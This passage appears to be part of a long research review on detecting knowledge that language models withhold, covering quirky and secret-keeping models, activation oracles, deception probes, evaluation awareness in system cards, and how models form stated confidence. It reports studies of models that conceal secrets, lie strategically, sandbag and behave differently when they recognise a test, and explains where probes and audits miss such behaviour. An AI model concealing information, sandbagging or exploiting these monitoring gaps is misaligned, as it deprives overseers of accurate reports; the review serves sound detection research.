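| Training example, sound | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training example, obvious bug | No | No | No | No |
| New example, subtle flaw | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The theorem covers any training strategy that rewards agreement with the evaluator's best guess, when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some outside it. If the strategy does not distinguish between agents that do equally well in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest agent.

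Under the paper's assumptions, if the feedback contains mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes do less harm, since the agent can't learn to reproduce them.

The theorem depends mainly on the assumption of indifference. A real training method may favor one of the two agents, perhaps because it is simpler to learn, and the theorem doesn't establish which one or how often. It also applies to idealized agents that respond perfectly to any change in their environment. The assumption that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables seems less of a weakness, because without it an honest answer would be harder even to define.

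Friedl and colleagues suggest that feedback could come from interpretability, the study of model internals, though they offer no solution. Two agents that behave identically in training may compute their answers differently, and reading their hidden states could reveal the difference. But a probe trained on the engineer's labels could also learn to predict either correctness or the engineer's approval, and experiments are needed to find out which.

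### A model that gives Bob's answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models for such an experiment. They trained a separate copy of each of eight open-weight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of yes-no questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. They trained each model to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when "Bob" appeared. For example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 27 + 41 = 78 true and 27 + 41 = 68 false. He thinks a city is in the Northern Hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, and he calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

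They then trained linear probes on Alice's prompts only. On these prompts, the right answer and the model's output agree, so a probe could learn to predict either. On Bob's prompts, the two differ wherever Bob disagrees with Alice. In those cases, a probe that tracks the right answer has an AUROC near 1, while a probe that tracks the model's output has an AUROC near 0.

In the middle layers, the probes mostly tracked the right answer, even when the model gave Bob's. In later layers, they sometimes predicted the model's output instead. The choice of layer therefore matters, but someone with an untrusted model would have no Bob labels to guide it. Mallen and colleagues propose using the earliest layer where a probe's advantage over chance, measured on Alice's prompts, is at least 95 percent of its advantage at the best layer. This rule needs no knowledge of Bob, but they proposed it after seeing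 that middle layers transferred better, so its success here is not an independent test.

To summarize the results, they measured how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts a probe recovers:

share recovered = (AUROC(probe) − AUROC(floor)) / (AUROC(ceiling) − AUROC(floor))

A probe trained to give Bob's answers on Bob's prompts sets the floor, and a probe trained to give the right answers on Alice's prompts sets the ceiling. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89 percent of the gap between the two.

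A harder test is closer to the situation in the theorem. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, which stand for those that people can check, and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe scored 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered 75 percent of the gap (calculated from unrounded scores). The share ranged from 92 percent on hemispheres and reviews to 40 percent on science questions. On two datasets the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes, so there was almost no gap to recover.

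Contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels, recovered 54 percent when Mallen and colleagues trained it on Alice's easy questions, but only 15 percent when they trained it on all the questions, including Bob's. Adding questions that nobody can label made the results worse, even though a method that needs no labels ought to benefit from them.

Besides predicting the right answer, probes can help detect when a model is processing a question in an unusual way. Mallen and colleagues recorded the probes' scores at every layer for Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new set of scores was from the usual pattern. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of about 0.95. The detector did much worse on datasets where the model behaved similarly under both names, which suggests that it mostly picked up the change in how the model answered rather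 than the name "Bob" itself.

These models are a fair stand-in for a model that can answer correctly but has learned to reproduce errors in its training data, but not for one that hides something on purpose. A model of the first kind might write insecure code whenever a prompt resembles the careless code it saw in training. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss a similar model that was trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice. They think the model is probably carrying out a trained response and not trying to make Alice believe anything.

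The training may also have made probing easier. The same model had to answer correctly for Alice, so it had to keep its ability to work out the right answer. For most of the quirky models, the training also changed few of the weights. When Mallen and colleagues adjusted all the weights, the share that the best method recovered fell from 76 to 69 percent.

### Models with a secret

The models in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* come closer to concealment, because Cywiński and colleagues trained them to use a piece of information and deny having it. Two groups are based on Gemma 2 9B. One gives hints about a secret word without ever writing it, and the other gives advice that suits a user of one gender but denies knowing the user's gender. The third group, based on Llama 3.3 70B, follows an encoded instruction but never reveals it.

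Cywiński and colleagues used a smaller language model as an auditor. It read an exchange with the secret-keeping model and tried to guess the secret, sometimes with extra information from one of several techniques. Two of the techniques read hidden states. The logit lens compares a middle layer's hidden state with the vocabulary, as a model normally does after its last layer, and produces a list of likely words. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a hidden state into a small number of features, drawn from a large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something people can name.

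On ordinary requests, such as asking for a hint, both techniques raised the auditor's success in most settings. The same readings from the original models, before they were trained on the secrets, gave little or no help, so the auditor was using traces of the secret and not just clues in the request. Lists of words helped more than descriptions of features, probably because the secrets were so specific.

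The results were different when the auditor directly tried to make the model reveal its secret. The models usually refused, and the refusals gave the auditor no useful information. Reading hidden states still helped, except with the secret word, but indirect questioning worked much better. Some indirect approaches succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on the user's gender and the encoded instruction. They did less well on the secret word because training had specifically suppressed it.

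Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case the secret may not appear in its hidden states. The secret is still stored in the weights, but a probe or a logit lens detects only what the model computes for a particular text. By contrast, in an earlier study of secret-word models, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), the probability of one model's secret word, "smile", peaked around layers 30 to 37 while the model was giving hints, although it never wrote the word. Someone looking for a secret in hidden states should therefore give the model a task that requires the secret, because the model may be able to answer a direct accusation without using it.

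Artificial secrets can also make internal methods look better than they are. In a first draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models without any unrelated conversations. This shifted the hidden states toward the secret on every topic and made the internal methods "unrealistically effective". The results above come from later models, trained with at least ten times as many unrelated examples as secret ones.

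Indirect questioning therefore worked better than the internal methods on these models. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a longer conversation might also have uncovered the secrets, which makes it hard to show that the internal methods were needed. Those methods might compare more favorably on a model that keeps secrets better. But secrets that arise during ordinary training may be represented in a more scattered way, which would make hidden states harder to read too.

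### Asking another model what the hidden states contain

A probe answers only the question that its labels define. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer any question about another model's hidden states. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with extra training. Its prompt contains a question, such as "Is this statement true?", and some placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, Karvonen and colleagues add the hidden states they want to ask about to the oracle's own hidden states at those placeholders:

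h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

Here h is the oracle's own hidden state, v is the hidden state from the model under study, and the bars denote length. If h has length 50 and v has length 200, the oracle receives v scaled down to a quarter of its length. This scaling keeps hidden states from different layers at a length the oracle can handle.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions that the studied model had received, others were yes-no questions about a text, and the rest were requests for the words just before or after the text that produced the hidden states. All the hidden states came from the original model, not from a version with a secret.

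The oracles nevertheless worked on Cywiński and colleagues' secret-keeping models. The oracle identified the encoded instruction 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier internal method. It found the secret word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent. On two of the three kinds of secret, it did at least as well as the best questioning technique. Better ways of reading hidden states can therefore close some of the gap, but the oracle is still a weak tool because it usually misses the secret word.

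An oracle may answer correctly without reading what the model knows. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the hidden states and then answers from that text. Text inversion can't easily explain success on the secret word, which appears nowhere in the prompt. Success on the encoded instruction is weaker evidence, because the instruction is in the prompt and an oracle might reconstruct and decode it.

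Karvonen and colleagues tested for text inversion by training models on facts about 100 invented people. They gave the oracle the hidden states for a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked for her favorite food. Oracles for the open-weight models were right about 14 percent of the time, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35 percent of the time. The open-weight models themselves correctly answered more than 80 percent of open-ended questions about these people, so their own answers revealed far more than their internals did. One plausible reason is that a model does not have to retrieve Maria Silva's favorite food to read her name, just as it does not have to retrieve its secret to refuse a question.

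An oracle can also compare two versions of a model. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on narrow kinds of bad advice, such as risky financial tips, mixed with normal conversation. They ran the original and new versions on the same innocuous prompt, subtracted the original's hidden states from the new version's, and gave the oracle the differences. An auditor could typically identify the subject of the bad advice from the oracle's descriptions. This approach worked about as well as an earlier internal method that needs tuning for each task, and slightly better than questioning alone.

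Oracles are not trained to express doubt, so they often answer when they have little evidence, and some of those answers are wrong. Someone who uses an oracle to check whether a model is hiding something has to decide whether to trust the oracle's answer.

### Probes for deliberate deception

A model that withholds knowledge may also be trying to mislead someone. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, trained probes to detect such attempts in Llama 3.3 70B. They tested the probes on situations unlike their training data, including one where the model conceals that it has traded shares on inside information and another where it deliberately does badly on a safety test (sandbagging).

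*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, of the probe types tested, logistic regression was the best at distinguishing deceptive responses from unrelated conversations. The types did about equally well at distinguishing deceptive responses from honest ones. The second comparison is more informative, because a probe could separate a conversation about insider trading from an unrelated one based on the subject, or on the pressure the model is under, without detecting any deception.

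Smith and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to test such probes. (Chughtai worked on both studies.) They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to create a false belief in someone to achieve something. Anyone who labels an example "deceptive" is therefore making a claim about what the model believes and what it is trying to do, and a transcript may not be enough to establish either.

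They borrow a comparison from the study of animals. A dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it still whines when the owner is plainly sceptical, the simpler explanation is more plausible. The equivalent test for a language model is to change what the prompt says about the other party's beliefs and see whether the model adjusts. This takes careful work for each kind of behaviour, and datasets of thousands of transcripts are usually built without it.

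Role-play adds to the difficulty. Ordinary chat models seldom deceive anyone unprompted, so researchers often put them in fictional situations that encourage deception. Smith and colleagues cite Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' work as one example. The model may then be following an instruction to play a dishonest character, with no intention of misleading the person who wrote the prompt, and it is unclear whether a good deception detector should react to this. The same ambiguity may explain some of the failures that von Klinski and colleagues found when their models answered as conspiracy theorists.

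A prompt can also change what the model believes, so a model that gives one answer with no context and the opposite answer after reading a prompt isn't necessarily lying. Smith and colleagues show cases where the prompt seems to have persuaded the model, and the second answer is therefore better described as honest.

Kretschmar and colleagues, who compiled the Liars' Bench dataset in 2025, ask only whether a model lies, which they define as stating something it believes to be false. This narrower question doesn't require establishing a motive, but it still requires knowing what the model believes in the context where it speaks. Smith and colleagues expect that to cause similar problems. They have similar doubts about models trained to deceive, since training a model to say false things doesn't establish why it says them.

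This objection seems right for deception, but it is weaker against the work on secrets. Cywiński and colleagues' hint tests confirmed that a model held its secret word, whether or not it meant to mislead anyone. It is easier to establish whether a model holds a piece of information than why it withholds it, so tests of internal methods are more reliable when they address only whether the model holds the information.

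A related problem with sparse autoencoder features is that people or other models have to label them, and the labels may be wrong. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that features labeled as related to deception failed to prevent clear cases of strategic lying. Either the labels were poor or the lying depended on computations spread over many features. In a separate insider trading test with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the features showed distinct patterns when responses were sorted by whether the model made the trade, found the trade without making it, or did neither. This shows that features can reflect whether a model goes along with wrongdoing, which isn't the same as whether it lies.

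### Checks on released models

Developers have begun to use these methods on their own models. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a published document about the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reports that it tried activation oracles and sparse autoencoder features in its alignment assessment, along with attribution graphs, which trace how parts of a model's computation contribute to an output.

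Much of this work concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves honestly because it suspects a test might behave differently elsewhere, so passing an honesty test is weaker evidence of honesty if the model recognized the test. The model's output may not reveal this suspicion, so internal methods are a natural way to look for it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for withheld knowledge in Claude Opus 4.6. The method uses two copies of the model. One turns a hidden state into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. Training needs no labels. It rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the hidden state. In the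 audit before release, the descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or understandable to people, since the second copy only has to be able to decode them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods, including changes to the prompt. They also tested the descriptions on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Auditing agents that could read the descriptions did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. This result is stronger evidence than the cases from Claude, where nobody knew the right answer in advance. Claude's silence about a test is also not necessarily concealment, since it may have said nothing because nobody asked.

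Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 4.6 for deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) while suppressing its internal representations of evaluation awareness. Such an experiment can show whether a model's good behaviour on a test depends on recognizing that it is being tested.

Anthropic used the internals of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, to decide which transcripts to examine. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of that model's system card, an automated system sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in the top 1 percent for activity of features for concepts such as deception or reward hacking. It then grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered them for worrying behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same site, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". The doubts about labels matter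 less here because the features were used to select transcripts, not to determine whether the model had lied. A mislabelled feature wastes some effort on harmless transcripts. It can also leave a deceptive transcript unflagged, and this kind of search gives no estimate of how often that happens.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a check for "verbalized metagaming", which means that the model, in the reasoning it writes before answering, considers how it will be graded or rewarded. The check therefore misses anything the model doesn't write down. In an update to the card, OpenAI adds that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and asks readers to weigh the results alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

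By November 2026 Anthropic was publishing a score based on internals. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a judge rated evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results.

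| Model | Share of transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

cheema objects that the card says little about what the awareness does. A model that takes a situation for a test might behave better than usual, or it might take the stakes less seriously and behave worse, and the two would call for opposite corrections to the audit's results. The score reveals something that the model may not mention, but not how far it should lower anyone's confidence in the model's behaviour. Suppressing the awareness and repeating the audit, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6, is one way to measure that.

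## What does a model's stated confidence measure?

When a user asks a model how sure it is of an answer, the model generates its stated confidence one token at a time, like any other text. This process doesn't guarantee that the stated confidence reflects an assessment of the answer. It might depend only on what people usually write in similar contexts, or on how probable the answer's words were.

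Kumaran and colleagues traced where a model's stated confidence comes from, mainly in Gemma 3 27B answering trivia questions. Their prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and then instructions to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It ended with "Confidence:", after which the model wrote its choice.

### Computed when asked, or stored while answering?

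The study compared two hypotheses about when a model computes its stated confidence. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model computes a rating from the question and answer only when it reaches the final colon. Under the cached retrieval hypothesis, the model evaluates the answer while processing it, stores the result in a nearby hidden state, and retrieves it when the prompt asks for a rating.

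The line break after the answer is a good place to test this. Its hidden state depends only on earlier text, so it can't reflect the instructions that follow. (The prompt does open by mentioning "an answer you previously provided", which might hint that a judgment is coming.)

In the first experiment, which used steering, Kumaran and colleagues averaged the line break's hidden states for 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the difference doesn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding this direction to the line break's hidden states on other questions raised stated confidence and subtracting it lowered it, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of 62. A direction computed in the same way at the final colon worked best later, in layers 30 to 35. Steering the token just after the line break had no effect.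 These results are evidence against the just-in-time hypothesis, which implies that the line break carries no confidence signal to change.

But steering adds an artificial vector that might be unlike anything the model normally uses. The patching experiment used the model's own hidden states instead. Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer's tokens with average values, which lowered stated confidence to the lowest class, and then restored a single hidden state from the undamaged run. Restoring the line break's hidden state at layer 25 recovered 24 percent of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's recovered none. So the line break's ordinary hidden state contains enough information to restore part of the rating even when the model can't read the answer. In a companion test, replacing only the line break's hidden state with an average partly disrupted the ratings.

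The line break might still hold only a summary of the answer, which later layers use to work out a rating. To rule this out, Kumaran and colleagues copied the line break's hidden state from one question into the run for another. Copying from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, and the reverse raised it. Copying between questions with similar ratings had much less effect. A summary of the answer to a different question would not help in judging the current answer, so the copied state must have carried something about confidence.

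The last experiment blocked attention between chosen tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9.

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon reading the question and answer | about 10%, the same as for an irrelevant token | none |
| Final colon reading the line break | about 21% | 30–36 |
| Line break reading the answer | about 20% | 22–28 |

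The first row rules out the model computing its confidence afresh at the colon from the question and answer. The other two rows suggest that information about confidence passes from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

With the longer prompt, preventing every later token from attending to the answer changed 70 percent of the ratings. When only the line break could attend to it, 40 percent still changed, so other tokens must also use the answer directly. Kumaran and colleagues call cached retrieval the dominant pathway but not the only one. "Dominant" seems a little strong given these figures, though the evidence that the model stores some assessment before it is asked for a rating is convincing.

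They found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons before answering. The one exception was that averaging out the line break's hidden state had no effect on Magistral's ratings, probably because information about confidence was also spread through the written reasoning, especially near its end.

### More than token probability

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma's confidence ratings only restate its token probabilities, in which case there would be little reason to ask for the ratings when the probabilities are available. They predicted the ratings from six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, such as the average and the lowest, which together explained 10 percent of the variation. Adding the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38 percent. Interventions on the token just before the answer, whose hidden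 state produces the answer's first word, had no effect on the ratings.

Kumaran and colleagues draw on a distinction from research on human and animal decisions. In a first-order account, the evidence that drives a choice also sets the confidence in it. In a second-order account, confidence comes from a partly separate evaluation, so a person can notice an error after making it. They argue that Gemma's confidence ratings fit the second account and reflect how well the answer suits the question.

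But the extra 38 percent is variation in the rating, and that variation may be unrelated to whether the answer is right. On these questions, average token probability predicted correctness slightly better than the rating did (AUROC 0.75 vs. 0.71).

### Standing by an answer

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) proposes that much of a model's confidence rating reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer. Its two-phase experiment is modelled on studies in which a rat makes a choice and then decides how long to wait for a reward. In the first phase, the model answers a question and, in a separate prompt, rates its confidence. Neither prompt mentions a later decision. In the second phase, the model sees its answer again and either commits, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, or abstains, which replaces it with "I don't know".

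Kumaran ran this on eight model configurations. Four answered immediately: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. The other four reasoned first: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B again, in its thinking mode. Each signal from the first phase then had two things to predict, whether the answer was right and whether the model would commit to it. The difference is the decision–truth gap:

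gap = AUROC(commit or abstain) − AUROC(right or wrong)

The models that answered immediately took two multiple-choice tests. Their stated confidence, given as one of the ten phrases, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.65. Token probability, which Kumaran recalibrated on separate questions, had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80. The table gives the results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

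| Model | Stated confidence, right or wrong | Stated confidence, commit or abstain | Token probability, right or wrong | Token probability, commit or abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness in every row, and in all four models on the second test, by 0.05 to 0.26. For token probability, this gap exceeded 0.05 in only two of the eight combinations of model and test. Among the reasoning models, stated confidence predicted the decision better in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median gap of 0.16.

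Stated confidence predicted the decision much better than it predicted the truth, but it wasn't always the best predictor of the decision. For GPT-4o and Qwen 3, token probability was better.

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the choice of measurement can change which of these signals looks better, even for the same answers, and notes that earlier studies disagreed. Token probability is a poor reference for reasoning models because, by the time they write a final answer, they often give its first token a probability close to 1. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare them.

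### Could a cut-off produce the gap?

Confidence can predict a model's decision to commit to an answer better than it predicts correctness, even if the rating is an honest estimate of correctness. Suppose a model gives four answers with confidence 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and commits whenever its confidence is above 0.7. The first and third answers are right. Confidence predicts the decision to commit perfectly, so its AUROC for that decision is 1. The right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so the AUROC for correctness is 0.75. The gap of 0.25 comes entirely from applying a cut-off to an imperfect estimate.

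Kumaran tests this explanation by removing from stated confidence the part that it shares with token probability, the best available measure of the evidence for an answer. With s for stated confidence and t for token probability, the remainder is

r = s − (a + b × t)

where a and b give the straight line that best predicts s from t. If stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness, Kumaran argues, r should be noise and predict nothing. If it also contains a readiness to commit, r should still predict the decision but not correctness.

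The models that answered immediately showed the second pattern. Removing token probability from stated confidence left a remainder with a median AUROC of 0.64 for the decision and 0.49 for correctness. In the reverse test, removing stated confidence from token probability left a remainder that predicted both, with medians of 0.63 for the decision and 0.69 for correctness.

This rules out one version of the cut-off explanation, in which the noise enters only when the model reports its confidence. But the model might form a single, partly mistaken estimate of its chance of being right and use it for both the rating and the decision. The mistakes would then be part of r, and they would predict the decision but not correctness. So the test shows that the rating and the decision share something unrelated to whether the answer is correct, which could be a separate readiness to commit or an error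 in the model's self-assessment.

### The decision in the hidden states

Kumaran also trained two linear probes on Gemma 4's hidden state just after its answer, before the model had seen the prompt for the decision. One predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of about 0.66, and the other predicted whether the model would later commit, with an AUROC of 0.94. Combining stated confidence (as a phrase and as a number) with token probability predicted correctness about as well but scored about 0.12 lower on the decision, so the hidden state added information mainly about what the model would do.

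The decision signal mostly appeared after the model answered. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the decision probe scored only 0.68. After the answer, the hidden states fell into two groups along the probe's direction. The smaller group contained 15.7 percent of the answers, close to the 15.3 percent on which the model later abstained.

To test whether the model uses this signal, Kumaran computed one direction from answers with high and low stated confidence and another from answers with high and low token probability. The two overlapped, so the steering used only the part of the first that is at right angles to the second:

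v′ = v − (v·u)u

Here v is the stated-confidence direction, u is the token-probability direction scaled to length 1, and v′ is v with its component along u removed. For example, if v is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), v′ is (0, 4). Steering Gemma 4 toward low confidence along v′ at the end of the decision prompt made it abstain more often. Steering toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained.

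The part of the token-probability direction perpendicular to v also changed the decision, which agrees with earlier steering experiments in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). The decision evidently depends on both signals. In Gemma 3 the two directions were too similar to separate, so the result for v′ comes from one model.

### Accuracy and confidence in different directions

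Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared the directions for accuracy and stated confidence in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured accuracy as the share of 50 attempts at each question that a model got right. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has had no training to follow instructions, a linear probe predicted this share before the model began its answer, with a correlation of 0.80. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chance of solving a problem without solving it. In the previous experiments, the model instead rated an answer it had already given.

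The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights stayed below 0.04 in every layer, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents how likely it is to be right almost separately from the confidence it will state.

Weights at right angles don't by themselves show that two signals are independent. Suppose one probe reads only the first number of a hidden state and another reads only the second. Their weights, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have a cosine of 0. But if the hidden states are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), the two probes always give the same score. What matters is how the scores vary together across real hidden states:

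covariance of the scores = wᵀΣv

where w and v are the two sets of weights and Σ records how the numbers in the hidden states vary together. Ying and colleagues' results on truth directions illustrate the same point. In spaces with thousands of dimensions, even two random directions are usually almost at right angles.

As a further check, Miao and Ungar found ten directions that predicted accuracy and ten that predicted stated confidence. When they removed the accuracy directions from the hidden states, a probe for stated confidence kept 96 to 99 percent of its predictive power. When they removed the confidence directions instead, a probe for accuracy kept 72 to 96 percent. In most layers, the highest correlation between any combination of the accuracy directions and any combination of the confidence directions was between 0.23 and 0.36. The two signals are therefore largely separate in this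 model, though not fully independent.

They also report that the relation between the accuracy and confidence directions reverses when a model is asked to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same reply. Here they computed the directions from differences between average hidden states instead of probe weights. When the model only rated its confidence, the directions were weakly aligned, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it did both, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, so hidden states that went with higher confidence tended to point away from those that went with higher accuracy.

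Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the effort of solving a hard problem gets mistaken for confidence. Their prompt, however, asked for the rating before the solution, and they read the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The reversal may be real, but it reflects the instruction to do both tasks rather than the effect of reasoning through the problem.

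### Steering the number toward accuracy

Miao and Ungar use the two directions to correct stated confidence in two stages. First, the accuracy probe estimates how likely the model is to solve the problem, and recalibration on held-out questions adjusts the estimate. Then they steer the model to state roughly that number. They choose the steering strength for each question from a curve, measured in advance, of average stated confidence at each strength. For example, Llama-3.1-8B stated an average confidence of 45 percent on mathematics problems without steering and 29 percent at a strength of −0.5. If the probe's adjusted estimate for a problem were 29 percent, the method would apply a strength of about −0.5.

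On mathematics problems this lowered the ECE in all three models.

| Model | ECE before steering | ECE after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

Miao and Ungar describe miscalibration as a failure to read out knowledge that the model already has. The training experiments in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) similarly suggest that calibration training mostly changes how late layers turn an existing signal into a stated number.

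But the accuracy estimate comes from the probe, which learned from labelled answers, rather than from the steered model itself. Steering makes the model state that estimate, which a user with access to the model's internals could read directly from the probe. The experiment does show that stated confidence is easy to change without retraining. In Llama and Mistral, a direction computed from mathematics problems also strongly changed stated confidence on general knowledge questions, but the effect was much weaker in Qwen.

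Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that inflate its stated confidence. They took wrong answers that two 3-billion-parameter models had given with high confidence, replaced each one in the prompt with the right answer, and asked for the rating again. In some cases, the model rated the right answer much lower than it had rated its own wrong one. Using these cases, they traced the inflated ratings to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and late layers. Removing the most important connections eliminated 74 to 79 percent of the models' preference for high ratings over low ones.

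Interventions on those components greatly improved calibration, but the improvement is partly misleading. In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the components' outputs with averages lowered the ECE from 0.570 to 0.018. Milder steering left a higher ECE of 0.063 but a better Brier score (0.146 compared with 0.161), which is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome. The Brier score also depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so the further reduction in ECE from 0.063 to 0.018 probably came with worse discrimination.

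Steering experiments also need a comparison with random directions. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) compared a direction for ambiguity with 20 random ones in Llama-3.3-70B. The ambiguity direction did better than most of the random ones in some settings, but not consistently across datasets and ways of asking for confidence.

### Self-evaluation or willingness to commit?

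Kumaran and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that stated confidence involves self-evaluation. The model stores a signal about its answer before it reads the request for a rating, that signal changes the rating, and token probability accounts for little of it. The two-phase experiment shows that the signal is a weak guide to whether the answer is correct and a better guide to whether the model will keep it.

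Both findings can be true if the model evaluates its answer and the evaluation is often wrong. A person who firmly believes something false will report high confidence and act on the belief. Their confidence predicts their actions better than it predicts the truth, but it is still a sincere assessment. Kumaran accepts something close to this and denies claiming that stated confidence is "not confidence".

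The commitment reading is harder to defend in a stronger version, where the rating merely reflects a decision the model has already made. Kumaran's standard prompt for the decision warned that some questions had no correct option and advised caution. Without the warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72 to 35 percent. The confidence ratings came from the earlier phase and were the same in both cases. So although the ratings can rank answers by how ready the model is to commit to them, they don't determine which ones it will commit to.

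In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three 32-billion-parameter models that reason at length. The models proposed an answer about eight times per question on average, but in about 87 percent of runs they gave the same answer every time. After each proposal, the model either finished or backtracked, often with a word such as "Wait".

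Cheng and colleagues computed a confidence direction from high and low stated confidence, and a commitment direction from proposals where the model finished or went on. In Qwen 3 32B, reversing the steering along either direction changed the probability of a backtracking word by about 0.64. The confidence direction moved stated confidence by 4.3 points on a scale from 0 to 9, while the commitment direction moved it by only 1.2. If stated confidence were just a report of readiness to commit, the commitment direction should have moved it much more.

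This comparison isn't conclusive, because ending a line of reasoning differs from sending an answer to a user. It is consistent with the idea that a model's evaluation of its answer influences both its stated confidence and what it does next, while the decision to stop also depends on other things. A more direct test would be to tell the model, before it rates its confidence, that a wrong answer will have serious consequences. The rating should fall if it measures willingness to commit to the answer, and stay the same if it measures how likely the model thinks the answer is to be correct.

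## Do internal signals predict errors better than the model's stated confidence?

A probe is trained on labelled answers, so it may predict a model's errors better than the stated confidence does because of the labels rather than the hidden states. A fair comparison should therefore recalibrate the stated confidence using the same labels and score both signals on the same answers. It should also test the probe on data unlike its training data, because users ask questions that no training set covers. Finally, it should include token probability and P(True), because a probe that only matches them doesn't reveal anything hidden.

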